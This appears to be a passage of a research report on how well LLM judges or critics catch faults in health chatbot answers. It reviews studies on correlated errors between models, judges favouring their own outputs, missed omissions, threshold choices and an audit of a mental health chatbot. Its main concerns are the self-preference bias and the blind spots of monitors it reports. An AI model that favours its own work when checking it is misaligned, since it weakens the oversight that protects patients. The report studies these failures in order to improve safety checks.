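Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models accept the same false claim:

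shared error = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. The first term is the overlap that chance alone would produce, and the second is the extra overlap that occurs because the models make similar mistakes.

Suppose the chatbot's model and the critic's model each accept 20% of false claims. If their errors were independent, both would accept 4% of false claims. With a correlation of 0.36, the average that Gorbett and colleagues measured for models of the same family in one of their tests, both accept 9.8%. With 0.26, their average for models of different families, both accept 8.2%. If the correlation stays at 0.36 but the critic accepts only 10% of false claims, both accept 6.3%. In this example, choosing a more accurate critic helps more than choosing one from a different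 family.

Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models and found that pairs from different families accepted the same false claim 8.9% of the time, compared with 9.8% for pairs from the same family. With a second method of measurement, the figures were 8.9% and 8.4%, so the overlap was slightly larger for pairs from different families. These results are only a rough guide to health chatbots, because they tested fixed claims rather than a chatbot's own answers and took the family figures from the models' internal activity rather than from written verdicts. They note that errors may be more closely related when one model judges text that another has written.

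There is stronger evidence that judges favour their own outputs. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, studied judges that decide whether an answer meets each of a list of criteria, which is close to what a critic does. They compared how often a judge wrongly passed failed criteria in its own answers and in those of unrelated models. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria for grading the replies, GPT-5 wrongly passed its own failures 1.54 times as often as those of unrelated models. If a critic like this missed 10% of the faults in another chatbot's answers, it would miss about 15% of the faults in its own. The bias was particularly strong for criteria on communication and on referring emergencies, and missing a fault in an emergency referral could be dangerous.

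However, several judges showed no such bias on HealthBench, and Llama 4 Maverick was stricter with its own answers than with other models' answers. These figures use a majority vote of five language models as the reference, not clinicians' judgment. *Play Favorites* (2025) found similar variety among older models. GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet clearly favored their own answers, while earlier versions of Claude showed almost no preference.

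In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues tested eight newer models on 620 questions from practising US physicians. Each model answered every question, then ranked all eight answers with the models' names hidden. Every model ranked its own answers higher than the other seven did, by 1.22 places on average. For the two Gemini models, the differences were 1.24 and 0.68 places. Removing the grading criteria didn't reduce the effect, and revealing the names reduced it only slightly. The models were probably responding to features such as style or formatting.

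A critic doesn't rank answers, so the judges' scores matter more here than their rankings. On a scale from 0 to 5, both Gemini models scored their own answers more than half a point higher than the other judges did, but two of the eight models scored theirs lower. A model may also score its own answers highly partly because it scores all answers leniently. Physicians hadn't finished reviewing the answers, so it isn't known whether the models' scores for their own answers or the other judges' scores were more accurate.

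Choosing another model may not remove the bias entirely. When Pakull and colleagues asked six models to compare hospital discharge summaries, all six tended to favour those written by a model over those written by people. The model that had written the summaries was less biased than some of the others, so the bias can't come mainly from a model recognising its own work.

The Mayo result is compatible with this. The judge there used the same model as the chatbot, but it also had a second knowledge base, detailed rules and the finished answer. Many of AIVA's faults may also have had little to do with gaps in the model's knowledge. If AIVA fails to find the right document, or sends a patient with a minor complaint to the emergency department, the same model may well detect the error when it checks the answer against a rule.

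Collaco and colleagues didn't try a judge from another company, which might have caught some of the 35 missed faults or missed more. They acknowledge that using related models may have influenced their results.

Using a different model from the chatbot's as the critic is reasonable, mainly because models tend to favor their own answers, but it is a weak safeguard and shouldn't outweigh accuracy. An operator can run several candidate critics, including the chatbot's own model, on the same clinician-reviewed answers and compare their recall at a similar false-flag rate. Kim and colleagues likewise recommend checking each pairing of model and judge against known correct answers.

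### Blind spots in shared rules and documents

Using a different model as the critic doesn't help catch a mistake in the material that both models use. Suppose the approved leaflet on back pain recommends ibuprofen with food and doesn't mention pregnancy. The chatbot repeats the leaflet. The critic compares the answer with the leaflet, finds support for every sentence, and passes it. This would happen even with models from different companies if both were instructed to treat the leaflet as authoritative.

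A gap in a ruleset that both models share has a similar effect. McGee and colleagues suspected such a gap at Flo Health. Either model may still have learned in training that ibuprofen is risky in late pregnancy, but the more strictly the prompt limits it to the approved material, the less likely it is to use that information.

An answer can be faithful to its sources and still be wrong. The three questions from Chowdhury and colleagues would reveal that a chatbot had retrieved a leaflet on the wrong subject, but they don't cover whether the leaflet is complete or up to date.

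The Mayo judge had some protection, because its separate knowledge base could contain guidance that AIVA had failed to retrieve. But it was prompted to judge clinical correctness mainly against the evidence gathered for each exchange, and Collaco and colleagues warn that overlap between the two systems' sources may have led to shared errors. A critic with a source that the chatbot doesn't use, such as a database of drug warnings, would be more likely to catch the ibuprofen answer. Sending cases with an empty guideline field to a clinician could also help, because the judge had no document to check those answers against.

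### What several critics can add

A panel of different models may not cover one critic's blind spots, because the models can make the same mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, using items each labelled by 100 people. A majority vote would have been right about 94% of the time if the models' mistakes had been unrelated, but it was right 72% of the time, about the same as the best single model.

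Kohli expresses the loss as a number of effective votes:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the result is 2.18, so the panel was equivalent to about two independent judges. Adding more judges of this kind could never raise the result above 2.6. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were unrelated. People disagree about many of the items, so the correlation may differ for plain medical errors.

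In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 had the correct answer on 98.4% of questions. A majority vote discards a lone correct objection. A panel of critics could avoid this by flagging an answer whenever any member objects, but this would also send every member's false alarms to clinicians.

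The medical evidence on using panels of models as judges is mixed. Pakull and colleagues found no measurable gain from their panel. Pombal and colleagues found that a five-model committee reduced self-preference but did not remove it. They found that the reduction came mostly from including good judges, and less from using judges from different families.

Disagreement within a panel can also mean that one model performs poorly. Liu and colleagues gave three small models identical instructions, and their average kappa was only 0.118. One of them classed nearly every answer as advice to see a doctor. If an operator sent every disagreement to a clinician, most of the reviews would result from that model's mistakes.

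Running one critic repeatedly adds even less independence than using a panel. Lyu and colleagues ran their judge three times at its most predictable setting and got identical verdicts, including the 55 that called for a crisis resource that was already there.

A panel can also consist of one model playing several roles. Aramaki (2026), in *A Multiassessment and Multiprofessional Agents Approach for Medical Chatbot Risk Estimation*, used GPT-4o to check 126 chatbot answers for medical, ethical and legal problems. In the basic version, the model assessed each answer, checked its assessment and then made a final decision. In the full version, three simulated specialists, such as a neurologist or a lawyer, checked the assessment instead and could consult retrieved documents.

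For medical problems, the full version missed 4 faulty answers instead of 11, but wrongly flagged 37 answers instead of 30. The published scores imply that 51 of the 126 answers were medically faulty, so recall rose from 78% to 92% and the false-flag rate from 40% to 49%.

The documents seem to have mattered more than the specialists. With specialists but no documents, the system classified only 29% of answers correctly on all three kinds of problem, compared with 63% for the basic version. With documents but no specialists, it reached 60%, the same as the full version. An operator with money for one improvement would probably gain more from giving its critic another source of evidence than from adding critics.

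## Which faults critics catch and which they miss

The Mayo Clinic judge caught 90% of faults overall, but LLM judges find some kinds of fault far more easily than others. They are worst at catching omissions, which is a serious weakness because Wu and colleagues traced more than 80% of severe errors in models' medical advice to omissions.

### Missing information

In *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested whether three judge models could tell complete answers to patients' questions from incomplete ones. The models were Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-5 Mini and OpenBioLLM-70B, which has extra medical training. Each scored answers on a three-point scale for missing content, on a five-point scale for potential harm, and against a checklist of what an answer to each question should contain.

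DeLucia and colleagues' first dataset, MedExpert, has 540 chatbot answers to questions that clinicians wrote about prenatal care and young adults' mental health. Clinicians marked what each answer left out and how much harm each omission could do. The researchers called an answer incomplete if it had an omission of moderate severity or worse, and 34% of the answers were incomplete.

The second dataset, 1,281 conversations from HealthBench, has weaker labels. Clinicians wrote criteria for each conversation, but GPT-4.1 graded the supposedly ideal answers against them. An answer that met fewer than three-quarters of its criteria counted as incomplete, and 77% of the ideal answers fell below that cut-off. The labels probably reflect the choice of cut-off as much as any danger to patients.

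DeLucia and colleagues measured the judges by AUC, the area under the curve that plots recall against the false-flag rate at every possible threshold. It equals the chance that a judge gives a randomly chosen faulty answer a worse score than a randomly chosen acceptable one, with ties counting as half:

AUC = P(faulty answer scores worse) + ½ × P(both score the same)

A perfect judge has an AUC of 1, and one that guesses has an AUC of 0.5. AUC doesn't depend on how common faults are, as precision does, or on where the operator sets the threshold, as recall does. A low AUC therefore means no threshold will make the judge work well.

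On MedExpert, the AUC ranged from 0.49 to 0.56, so the judges did little better than chance. On HealthBench, it ranged from 0.50 to 0.66. To catch 90% of the incomplete answers, clinicians would have had to read 90% to 92% of all answers. Reading the same number of answers chosen at random would have caught about as many. The best combination on HealthBench was GPT-5 Mini with the five-point scale. Based on its published precision and recall, clinicians would read 61% of the answers to find 68% of the incomplete ones, only slightly better than random selection.

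Changing the prompt mostly changed how many answers a judge flagged. With the three-point scale, Llama caught only 4% of the incomplete HealthBench answers. It caught 47% after the team added worked examples and told it to search for gaps, but it also raised more false alarms. With the five-point scale, GPT-5 Mini caught 93% of the incomplete MedExpert answers, but it flagged about nine in ten answers overall. Its flags were right 35% of the time, compared with 34% for random picks.

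Even when the judge correctly flagged an answer, its reason often differed from the clinician's. When both called an answer incomplete, they cited the same core omission in only 24.6% of cases and entirely different ones in 30.2%. The rest overlapped in part. GPT-5 Mini compared the reasons, so these percentages are approximate. In one example, a pregnant user asked about lifting weights. The clinician objected that the answer didn't warn her against weights that could drop on her abdomen. The judge flagged missing warnings about when to stop exercising and about conditions such as pre-eclampsia.

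If the critic flags a faulty answer for the wrong reason, the mistake does less harm when the flag sends the answer to a clinician than when the critique is used to rewrite it. A clinician who reads the whole answer may still notice the real gap, but one who checks only the critic's stated reason could dismiss that reason as trivial and clear a dangerous answer.

Depending on the scoring method, 50% to 81% of the judges' false flags were for gaps that clinicians considered inessential. In 49% to 77% of misses, the judge's explanation didn't mention the omission that worried the clinician. Worked examples helped the judges identify more omissions, but the judges often dismissed these as minor.

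Other evidence on omissions is mixed. *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (2025) evaluated health chatbots in India using GPT-4o and Sarvam-M as judges. The two models agreed with each other but missed omissions and subtle factual errors that human raters penalised. In *Healthier LLMs* (2026), which covered public health questions, two people reviewed 100 answers, and a GPT-OSS-120B judge agreed with them on completeness well enough for the researchers to rely on its scores. However, the study measured agreement rather than the share of omissions the judge caught. Its chatbots also answered from retrieved documents, which may have made it clearer what a complete answer should contain.

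DeLucia and colleagues did not use any of the strongest models of late 2026 as judges, and a stronger model might do better. But GPT-5 Mini, though much newer than Llama 3.3, still reached only 0.56 on the answers that clinicians themselves had labelled.

### Wrong instructions

Checking an answer should be easier when the judge has a fixed set of instructions to compare it with. Kaumenova, Chakraborty and colleagues tested this in *Correctness, Harmfulness, and Diversity of Large Language Models for Colonoscopy Preparation Assistance* (2026), using simulated patients who asked what they could eat, when to drink the laxative and which medicines to stop. The judges received the hospital's full instructions and examples of correct answers and common errors. The reference standard was medical raters' verdicts on 252 answers from 50 dialogues.

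| Judge | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 86.1% | 56% | 58% |
| o3 | 84.5% | 51% | 58% |
| GPT-5.1 | 82.1% | 45% | 55% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 79.0% | 63% | 40% |

The figures for DeepSeek-R1, o3 and GPT-5.1 are all consistent with a set containing 40 faulty answers. If so, DeepSeek-R1 would have caught 23 of them and missed 17, more than four in ten, though Kaumenova and colleagues call its misses "relatively infrequent". It would also have wrongly flagged 18 of the 212 acceptable answers (8%).

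Llama's reported precision and recall are inconsistent with its accuracy, but they become consistent if the two figures are swapped. If the table did swap them, Llama caught 25 of the 40 faults, more than any other model, and also raised the most false alarms, 38. An operator who ranked the four models by recall would then get a different order from the one in the published table.

Some of the false flags were defensible. In one answer, the chatbot wrongly classed Tylenol (paracetamol) as an anti-inflammatory drug. DeepSeek-R1 flagged the answer, but the raters accepted it because the mistake was harmless in context. The raters agreed on only about 82% of answers, so some of the judges' apparent errors may be errors in the reference standard.

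The team also worked out what would happen if DeepSeek-R1 blocked every answer it judged wrong. The same judgments show how many harmful answers it would have flagged for review. An answer counted as harmful if following it could spoil the preparation, break medication or fasting rules, or get the procedure cancelled.

| Model behind the chatbot | Harmful answers | Flagged by DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
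| Mistral Large | 33 | 22 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 30 | 12 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 1 |
| o3 | 10 | 1 |

DeepSeek-R1 flagged 34 of the 63 harmful answers (54%) from the two weaker chatbots but only 2 of the 19 (11%) from the two stronger ones, though these samples are small. The stronger chatbots probably made fewer blatant mistakes, so their remaining mistakes were harder to spot. If this holds elsewhere, an operator who upgrades the chatbot can't assume that the critic will still catch the same share of harmful answers.

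The most common of these faults across the chatbots was an omission, such as failing to say that the patient needs a driver or must stop drinking two hours beforehand. Most of the faults didn't plainly contradict the instructions. Even with the right document, the judge didn't always catch what the chatbot had left out.

### Unsafe therapy replies and suicide risk

Therapy chatbots can do harm by giving advice they shouldn't or by ignoring a danger. In *TherapyGym*, Huang, Chbeir and colleagues (2026) tested how well Claude 3.7 Sonnet, acting as a judge, caught both. They simulated 116 short therapy dialogues, with one model playing the patient and another the therapist. Two practitioners trained in cognitive behavioural therapy labelled the dialogues, mostly one practitioner per dialogue. The judge looked for four failures, and the published counts cover 97 dialogues for each.

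| Failure | Faulty dialogues flagged | Acceptable dialogues flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring a crisis or imminent risk | 21 of 26 (81%) | 31 of 71 (44%) | 40% |
| Ignoring serious trouble functioning | 38 of 43 (88%) | 32 of 54 (59%) | 54% |
| Ignoring abuse | 2 of 2 | 5 of 95 (5%) | 29% |
| Giving medical or medication advice | None occurred | 0 of 97 | None flagged |
| All four together | 61 of 71 (86%) | 68 of 317 (21%) | 47% |

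The overall recall of 86% is good, but the overall false-flag rate of 21% makes the judge look more selective than it would be in use. Nearly a third of the acceptable verdicts come from the medication category, where there were no faults to find. An operator would also send a dialogue to a clinician if it had a flag in any category. In the trouble-functioning category alone, the judge flagged 70 of the 97 dialogues, so clinicians would have had to read at least 72% of them.

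Since no chatbot had given medication advice, Huang and colleagues inserted it into 30 dialogues. Some of the advice named a drug and a dose, and some was more indirect. The judge caught all 30 cases and raised no false alarms on the unaltered versions. Medication advice is visible in the text, but to detect the other failures, the judge must decide whether the patient's words called for a response and whether the therapist's response was adequate.

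However, judges can find a missing response if their instructions describe it precisely. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) validated VERA-MH, a test of how chatbots treat users who may be suicidal. Three clinicians rated each of 90 simulated conversations on five aspects of the chatbot's behaviour, using a form with 30 specific items, such as whether the chatbot asked clearly about suicidal thoughts and whether it named a 24-hour crisis service. Four judges used the same form.

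A majority of clinicians saw high potential for harm in 106 of the 450 ratings. Claude Sonnet 4.5 caught 82 of them (77%) and GPT-5.2 caught 90 (85%), with GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash in between. GPT-4o gave the high-harm rating 98 times, so between 8 and 16 were false alarms. It therefore wrongly flagged only 2% to 5% of the other 344 ratings, far below the *TherapyGym* judge's false-flag rate for an ignored crisis.

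Many of the harmful ratings were for something the chatbot had failed to do. In ratings of how it confirmed the user's risk, clinicians faulted it 53% of the time for not establishing whether the user was suicidal or currently unsafe, and GPT-4o did so 50% of the time. GPT-4o was less sensitive to the chatbot diagnosing the user with a mental health condition, objecting in 1% of ratings compared with 10% for clinicians.

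The judges agreed with the clinicians about as much as the clinicians agreed with each other. GPT-4o scored 0.81 against the clinicians' majority view on Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, and the clinicians scored 0.77 among themselves. Yet every judge missed at least 15% of the harmful ratings.

These figures come from Spring Health, the US mental health company that developed the test. Its employees wrote the paper and served as the clinicians. The clinicians found how the simulated users communicated only somewhat realistic, and the judges agreed with the clinicians more closely when users disclosed their suicidal thoughts openly. Real users who hint at their intentions may be harder to assess.

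### Strict and lenient judges

So far, most of the judges with high recall have also raised many false alarms. Another such judge appears in *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (Afrasyab, 2026), a study of overconfident answers. Four current chatbots answered medical questions, many of which lacked important information. An answer counted as unsafe if it gave a firm diagnosis or treatment anyway, without admitting the uncertainty or asking for the missing information. In the ibuprofen case, an example would be recommending a tablet to a woman of childbearing age without asking whether she was pregnant.

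The judge, GPT-5.4-nano, labeled 44% of a sample of 120 answers unsafe, while the majority of three physicians labeled 6.7% unsafe. The judge flagged every answer that the physician majority considered unsafe, but the majority agreed with only 15% of its flags.

The sample contained too few unsafe answers to measure recall well, so Afrasyab assembled 72 more that were more likely to be unsafe. Some were answers to questions with information removed, and others came from chatbots told to give a definite answer. Afrasyab chose them without looking at any judge's verdicts. Selecting answers that the judge had already flagged would have inflated its recall. Physicians could assess 66 of the answers and found six unsafe. GPT-5.4-nano flagged all six, along with 27 of the 60 safe ones, a false-flag rate of 45%. With only six unsafe answers, its true recall could be as low as 61%.

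Much of this strictness came from the model rather than the task. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 3,534 of the same answers under identical instructions. GPT-5.4-nano rated 1,147 answers unsafe that Sonnet rated safe, while Sonnet rated only 15 unsafe that GPT-5.4-nano rated safe. Physicians reviewed a sample of the answers that only GPT-5.4-nano had rated unsafe, and agreed with Sonnet's rating on all 46 that they could assess. Afrasyab had excluded one of the three physicians from this comparison because their ratings were unreliable.

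Sonnet's low number of false alarms doesn't necessarily make it the better critic, because it may also miss many unsafe answers. It scored only one of the six unsafe answers in the second sample, so its recall is unknown.

GPT-5.4-nano's strictness also varied with the chatbot. For answers from Gemini 3.5 Flash, the share it labeled unsafe was 54 percentage points higher than the share Sonnet labeled unsafe. For answers from Grok 4.3, the gap was only about 5 points. Replacing the model behind a chatbot could therefore change the number of flags even if the quality of its answers stayed the same.

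Other judges are too lenient. *Validation Bias in Large Language Model Responses to Cancer Treatment Queries* (Kouzy, Vinjamuri and colleagues, 2026) studied whether chatbots go along with mistaken beliefs about cancer treatment. A scripted user asks about a treatment, mentions a friend's experience with it, seeks confirmation that it is safe or dangerous, and then asks the chatbot to write promotional material. GPT-5-mini scored the replies as strong, moderate or weak.

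Two medically trained people also scored 88 of the conversations. After the team settled their disagreements, 42 conversations were rated strong and 46 were marked down. The judge rated 61 as strong and marked down only 27. Even if all 27 were among those 46, the judge would have caught only 59% of the conversations that fell short.

Only two of the 88 conversations were weak by the human standard, so the test can't show how well the judge detects the worst replies, which were the focus of the study. Kouzy and colleagues acknowledge this and conclude that their published rates of unsafe replies are probably too low.

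The same model can be strict or lenient depending on the scoring method and the material. GPT-5 Mini flagged about nine answers in ten in one of DeLucia and colleagues' tests but was too lenient here. An operator therefore can't look up whether a model is strict and adjust for it.

Counting a judge as correct when it matches any one annotator can also hide its leniency. Kouzy and colleagues report that their judge agreed with at least one of two annotators 86% of the time on average. On the accuracy of the evidence, it matched at least one of them in 81% of conversations but each individual annotator in only 63% to 65%. Li and colleagues describe a larger gap in another study, where a judge matched at least one clinician 83% of the time but the majority only 51%. When clinicians disagree, a judge can match one of them while missing a fault that most of them would want flagged.

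### Different criteria and languages

The studies above relied mainly on simulated users or questions written for testing. *Human Evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* used real questions from community health workers in Rwanda who wanted help with clinical decisions. Six clinicians and five model judges scored answers from people and from models on 11 criteria. The scores from the best judge, Claude Opus 4.1, were equivalent to the clinicians' on only four criteria. Combining judges into a jury raised that to five. GPT-5 consistently scored answers too harshly, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored them too leniently.

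The judges did substantially worse on material in Kinyarwanda, Rwanda's national language, than in English, and they were also less cost-effective. The human raters in *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* also noticed language-specific weaknesses that the judges missed. If an operator validates its critic in English, the results may not apply to users who write in another language.

The loss may be small for languages that are well represented in a model's training. In *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026), trained annotators and a GPT-5.4-mini judge checked the same 3,864 items in English and Chinese sessions, where each item was a specific point that the answer either met or didn't. They agreed on 95.4% of items, and on more than 91% for every type of task and criterion in both languages. The study doesn't report recall, though, so the judge may still have missed many of the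 unmet items.

### What makes a fault easier to catch

Judges have come closest to perfect scores on planted faults. Lim, He and colleagues (2025), in *MATRIX*, took 80 safe dialogues in which a chatbot collects a patient's medical history and had a model write two hazardous versions of each. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 99.9% of the hazardous dialogues on average over five runs and wrongly flagged 16% of the safe ones. Ten clinicians, each reading 24 dialogues, caught 95% of the hazardous dialogues and also wrongly flagged 16% of the safe ones.

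The judge's criteria and the planted hazards came from the same safety analysis, so the judge was given criteria that matched the hazards. Almost every model tested recognised a summary that contradicted the conversation. The models had more trouble judging how the chatbot handled small talk, or whether it had asked properly about a symptom. Flo Health's Critic also did well on written examples of broken rules but later missed faults in real conversations.

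The table compares one judge from each of the main tests. Several of the false-flag rates are calculated from published counts or percentages.

| Fault | Judge | Recall | False-flag rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted medication advice | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 0% |
| Planted hazards in history-taking | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.9% | 16% |
| Harmful handling of suicide risk | GPT-4o | 77–85% | 2–5% |
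| Faulty colonoscopy instructions | DeepSeek-R1 | 58% | 8% |
| Ignored crisis in therapy | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 81% | 44% |
| Overconfident answers | GPT-5.4-nano | 100% (6 of 6) | 45% |
| Omissions in MedExpert | GPT-5 Mini | 93% | About 89% |

Explicit criteria seem to explain part of the difference. The VERA-MH form has the judge check whether the chatbot asked about suicidal thoughts. The *TherapyGym* judge had only a brief question about whether the therapist failed to address a crisis, with no description of an adequate response. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026), a study of general chatbot safety, provides similar evidence. Its judges agreed fairly well on whether a chatbot had refused a violent request, but poorly on whether its reply was culturally sensitive. At least one judge must be wrong when they disagree, although they can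 also agree and all be wrong.

Checking an answer against a checklist may be much easier for a model than writing the checklist. When DeLucia and colleagues gave their judges the clinicians' own criteria for each HealthBench question, the AUC rose to between 0.85 and 0.93. On MedExpert, where the models had to write their own checklist, it was 0.50 or 0.51. DeLucia and colleagues point out that the HealthBench figures are inflated because GPT-4.1 had used the same criteria to produce the labels. The figures still suggest that the models could apply a checklist consistently and mainly struggled to know what a clinician would put on it.

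Evidence helps most when the judge can compare it with something the chatbot wrote. In *Healthier LLMs*, the judge and the human reviewers agreed fairly well on faithfulness (whether an answer sticks to its sources), but both had the most trouble with factual consistency. The colonoscopy judges had all the evidence they needed and still missed at least 15 of 40 faults. A judge can check a wrong statement against a document, but to catch a missing instruction it also has to work out which of the document's many instructions the patient needed.

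This is why critics generally catch errors in what the chatbot wrote more easily than omissions. A wrong dose is in the text to check, but any answer leaves out almost everything that could be said, so the critic has to identify which omissions matter. A precise rule gives it one thing to check for. In the ibuprofen case, a critic that only checks whether the answer is complete might flag the lack of a side-effects list and overlook the pregnancy. If a rule requires any advice on painkillers to take pregnancy into account, the critic has a specific warning to look for.

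No study has changed only the type of fault while keeping the judge, conversations and clinicians the same, so other differences may explain part of the pattern. For instance, the planted faults were better defined than natural ones, but they were probably also more obvious. Precise rules also help only with omissions that someone has anticipated.

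## From verdict to flag: thresholds, rare errors and workload

The recall and false-flag rates in the last table depend partly on the choice of prompt, scoring scale and cut-off. GPT-5 Mini, for example, reached 93% recall on omissions by flagging most answers. An operator makes the same kind of choice when setting a critic's threshold. A lower threshold catches more faults but gives clinicians more to read, and when faults are rare, most of the extra answers they read are acceptable.

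### Getting a score out of a verdict

To set a threshold, the operator needs the critic to return a graded verdict. If the critic returns just "pass" or "fail", the operator can make it stricter or more lenient only by rewriting the prompt, with unpredictable results.

One option is to have the critic rate its own confidence. The Mayo Clinic judge did this on a scale of high, medium or low, so an operator could flag every fail and every low-confidence pass. Collaco and colleagues suggest sending uncertain cases to physicians, but leave testing this to future studies. Confidence can be a poor guide to accuracy. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, compared the two for open models on eight datasets and found average confidence between 74% and 97%, but error rates from 3% to 80%.

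An operator can also calculate the judge's uncertainty from the probabilities that its model assigns to "true" and "false" when it writes its verdict, as Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) did in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*. This works only with models that reveal those probabilities.

An operator can get a score from any model by running the critic several times and either counting the fails as votes or averaging the ratings. The results can vary because language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a pass on one run and a fail on the next. In *CARE*, Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini judge five times whether each sentence of a medical summary was supported, partly supported or unsupported by the patient's records. They converted the ratings to 1, 0.5 and 0 and averaged them to get the score.

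The number of votes required to flag an answer makes a large difference for borderline answers. Suppose a critic runs four times on an answer, and each run independently has a chance q of producing a vote to flag it. The chance of at least one vote is 1 − (1 − q)⁴, and the chance of at least three is 4q³(1 − q) + q⁴.

| Chance that a single run flags the answer | At least 1 vote in 4 | At least 3 votes in 4 |
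|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99.99% | 95% |
| 50% | 94% | 31% |
| 10% | 34% | 0.4% |
| 0% | 0% | 0% |

With a threshold of one vote, the operator catches almost every answer that the critic would flag on most runs, but also flags a third of the answers that it would flag on only one run in ten. A chatbot may produce many answers of the second kind. Requiring three votes removes nearly all of those flags but misses most of the answers that the critic flags half the time.

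Neither threshold catches a fault that the critic misses on every run. Voting also multiplies the cost of running the critic, often without changing the verdict. In Bedi and colleagues' tests, GPT-5-mini's five ratings of a sentence were unanimous 63% to 90% of the time.

### Why most flags are false when faults are rare

In the invented table of 1,000 answers near the start of this report, the critic caught 80% of the faults, but its precision was only 14%, meaning that only 14% of the answers it flagged were faulty. A short formula gives the precision for any critic and any chatbot.

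Take N answers, of which a share p is faulty. A critic with recall r flags N × p × r of the faulty ones. If its false-flag rate is f, it also flags N × (1 − p) × f of the acceptable ones. Precision is the first number divided by the sum of both, and N cancels out:

precision = rp / (rp + f(1 − p))

The bottom half of the fraction, rp + f(1 − p), is the share of all answers that clinicians have to read.

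Flo Health's Critic had a recall of 95.76% and a precision of 84.16% on the written examples in Stage 1. McGee and colleagues don't give its false-flag rate, but we can work it out if we assume that half the test responses were bad. With p at 0.5, the formula shrinks to r / (r + f), so:

f = r × (1 − precision) / precision = 0.9576 × 0.1584 / 0.8416 ≈ 18%

In Stage 4, clinicians judged 47 of 5,195 dialogues inaccurate. If the Critic had kept the same recall and false-flag rate there, it would have flagged 45 of the 47, along with about 928 of the 5,148 acceptable dialogues. Fewer than 5% of those 973 flags would have been correct, down from 84%, entirely because inaccurate dialogues were rarer.

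This is only an illustration, because the share of bad responses in Stage 1 is assumed and the number of dialogues the Critic flagged in Stage 4 is unpublished. The Critic also checked product rules, so some of the 928 flags might have been correct because a follow-up question was missing, even though the medical content was fine. The Critic's recall was also probably lower on real conversations.

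By the same arithmetic, Flo Health's Stage 1 targets would be demanding in real use. At a prevalence of 0.9%, a critic with 90% recall reaches 80% precision only if it wrongly flags no more than about 0.2% of acceptable dialogues. Flo's staff wrote at most 132 good responses, which is too few to test whether a critic stays within that limit.

The Mayo judge had a recall of 90.2% and a false-flag rate of 5.4% on a chatbot that physicians faulted 28% of the time. The table compares this chatbot with one that is wrong 1% of the time.

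| Per 1,000 answers | 28% faulty, as measured | 1% faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Flags | 290 | 62 |
| Real faults among the flags | 251 | 9 |
| Precision | 87% | 14% |

On the right, clinicians read 62 answers instead of 290 despite the low precision, but they need about seven reviews to find each fault instead of slightly more than one. When faults are this rare, most of the answers they read are false flags. Halving the false-flag rate would therefore almost halve the workload, while raising recall to 100% would add only one answer per 1,000.

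The 14% figure is probably optimistic because a better chatbot's remaining mistakes may be harder to catch, as they seemed to be in the colonoscopy study.

### One vote or three: the Ash audit

*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) reports the effect of moving the threshold in an audit of 20,000 real conversations with Ash, a mental health chatbot from the US company Slingshot AI.

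Their judge looked for signs that the user was suicidal or at risk of self-harm, so it was closer to Grow Therapy's risk monitor than to a critic. Ash has a separate safety classifier, which reads users' messages and shows a banner with crisis resources when it detects a risk. Clinicians read only the conversations that the judge had flagged and the classifier had missed, and checked whether Ash had responded with crisis resources, such as the 988 hotline.

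The team randomly sampled 10,000 conversations from September 2025 and 10,000 from December, all from users who had agreed to share their data for research. The judge assessed each conversation four times, giving a yes-or-no verdict each time. Two psychologists reviewed the flagged conversations, and a third settled disagreements.

In September, one vote was enough to flag an answer. This produced more false alarms than the clinicians could keep up with, so in December the team required three votes. The judge's model and prompt stayed the same.

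| | September (at least 1 vote in 4) | December (at least 3 votes in 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations the judge flagged | 576 | 224 |
| Already detected by the classifier | 300 | 156 |
| Sent to clinicians | 276 | 68 |
| Confirmed suicide or self-harm risk | 45 | 35 |
| Share of reviews that confirmed a risk | 16% | 51% |
| Confirmed, but no crisis resources given | 3 | 0 |

The clinicians reviewed 75% fewer conversations but confirmed only 22% fewer cases. If September's conversations with three or four votes were like December's, about 10 of the other 208 reviews in September, or one in 21, led to a confirmed case. The estimate is rough because users may have behaved differently in the two months. Stamatis and colleagues don't report how many of the 45 confirmed cases had only one or two votes, which would have shown directly how many cases the higher threshold misses.

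All three failures involved self-harm rather than suicide. In one, the user wrote an ambiguous "SH" at the end of the session. In another, Ash got the user to commit to contacting another person but didn't give a hotline until two sessions later. In the third, Ash calmed the user down without mentioning crisis resources, though the user had received them a week earlier and received them again three days later. That user left feedback saying the urge to self-harm had gone away.

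Each of the three failures had received three or four votes, so the stricter threshold would also have caught them. None of the 318 September conversations with one or two votes was a failure. However, clinicians read only 276 conversations that month, including the three failures, so at least 45 of the 318 must have gone unread. The classifier must have detected those, and the team counted them as handled because the user had seen the banner.

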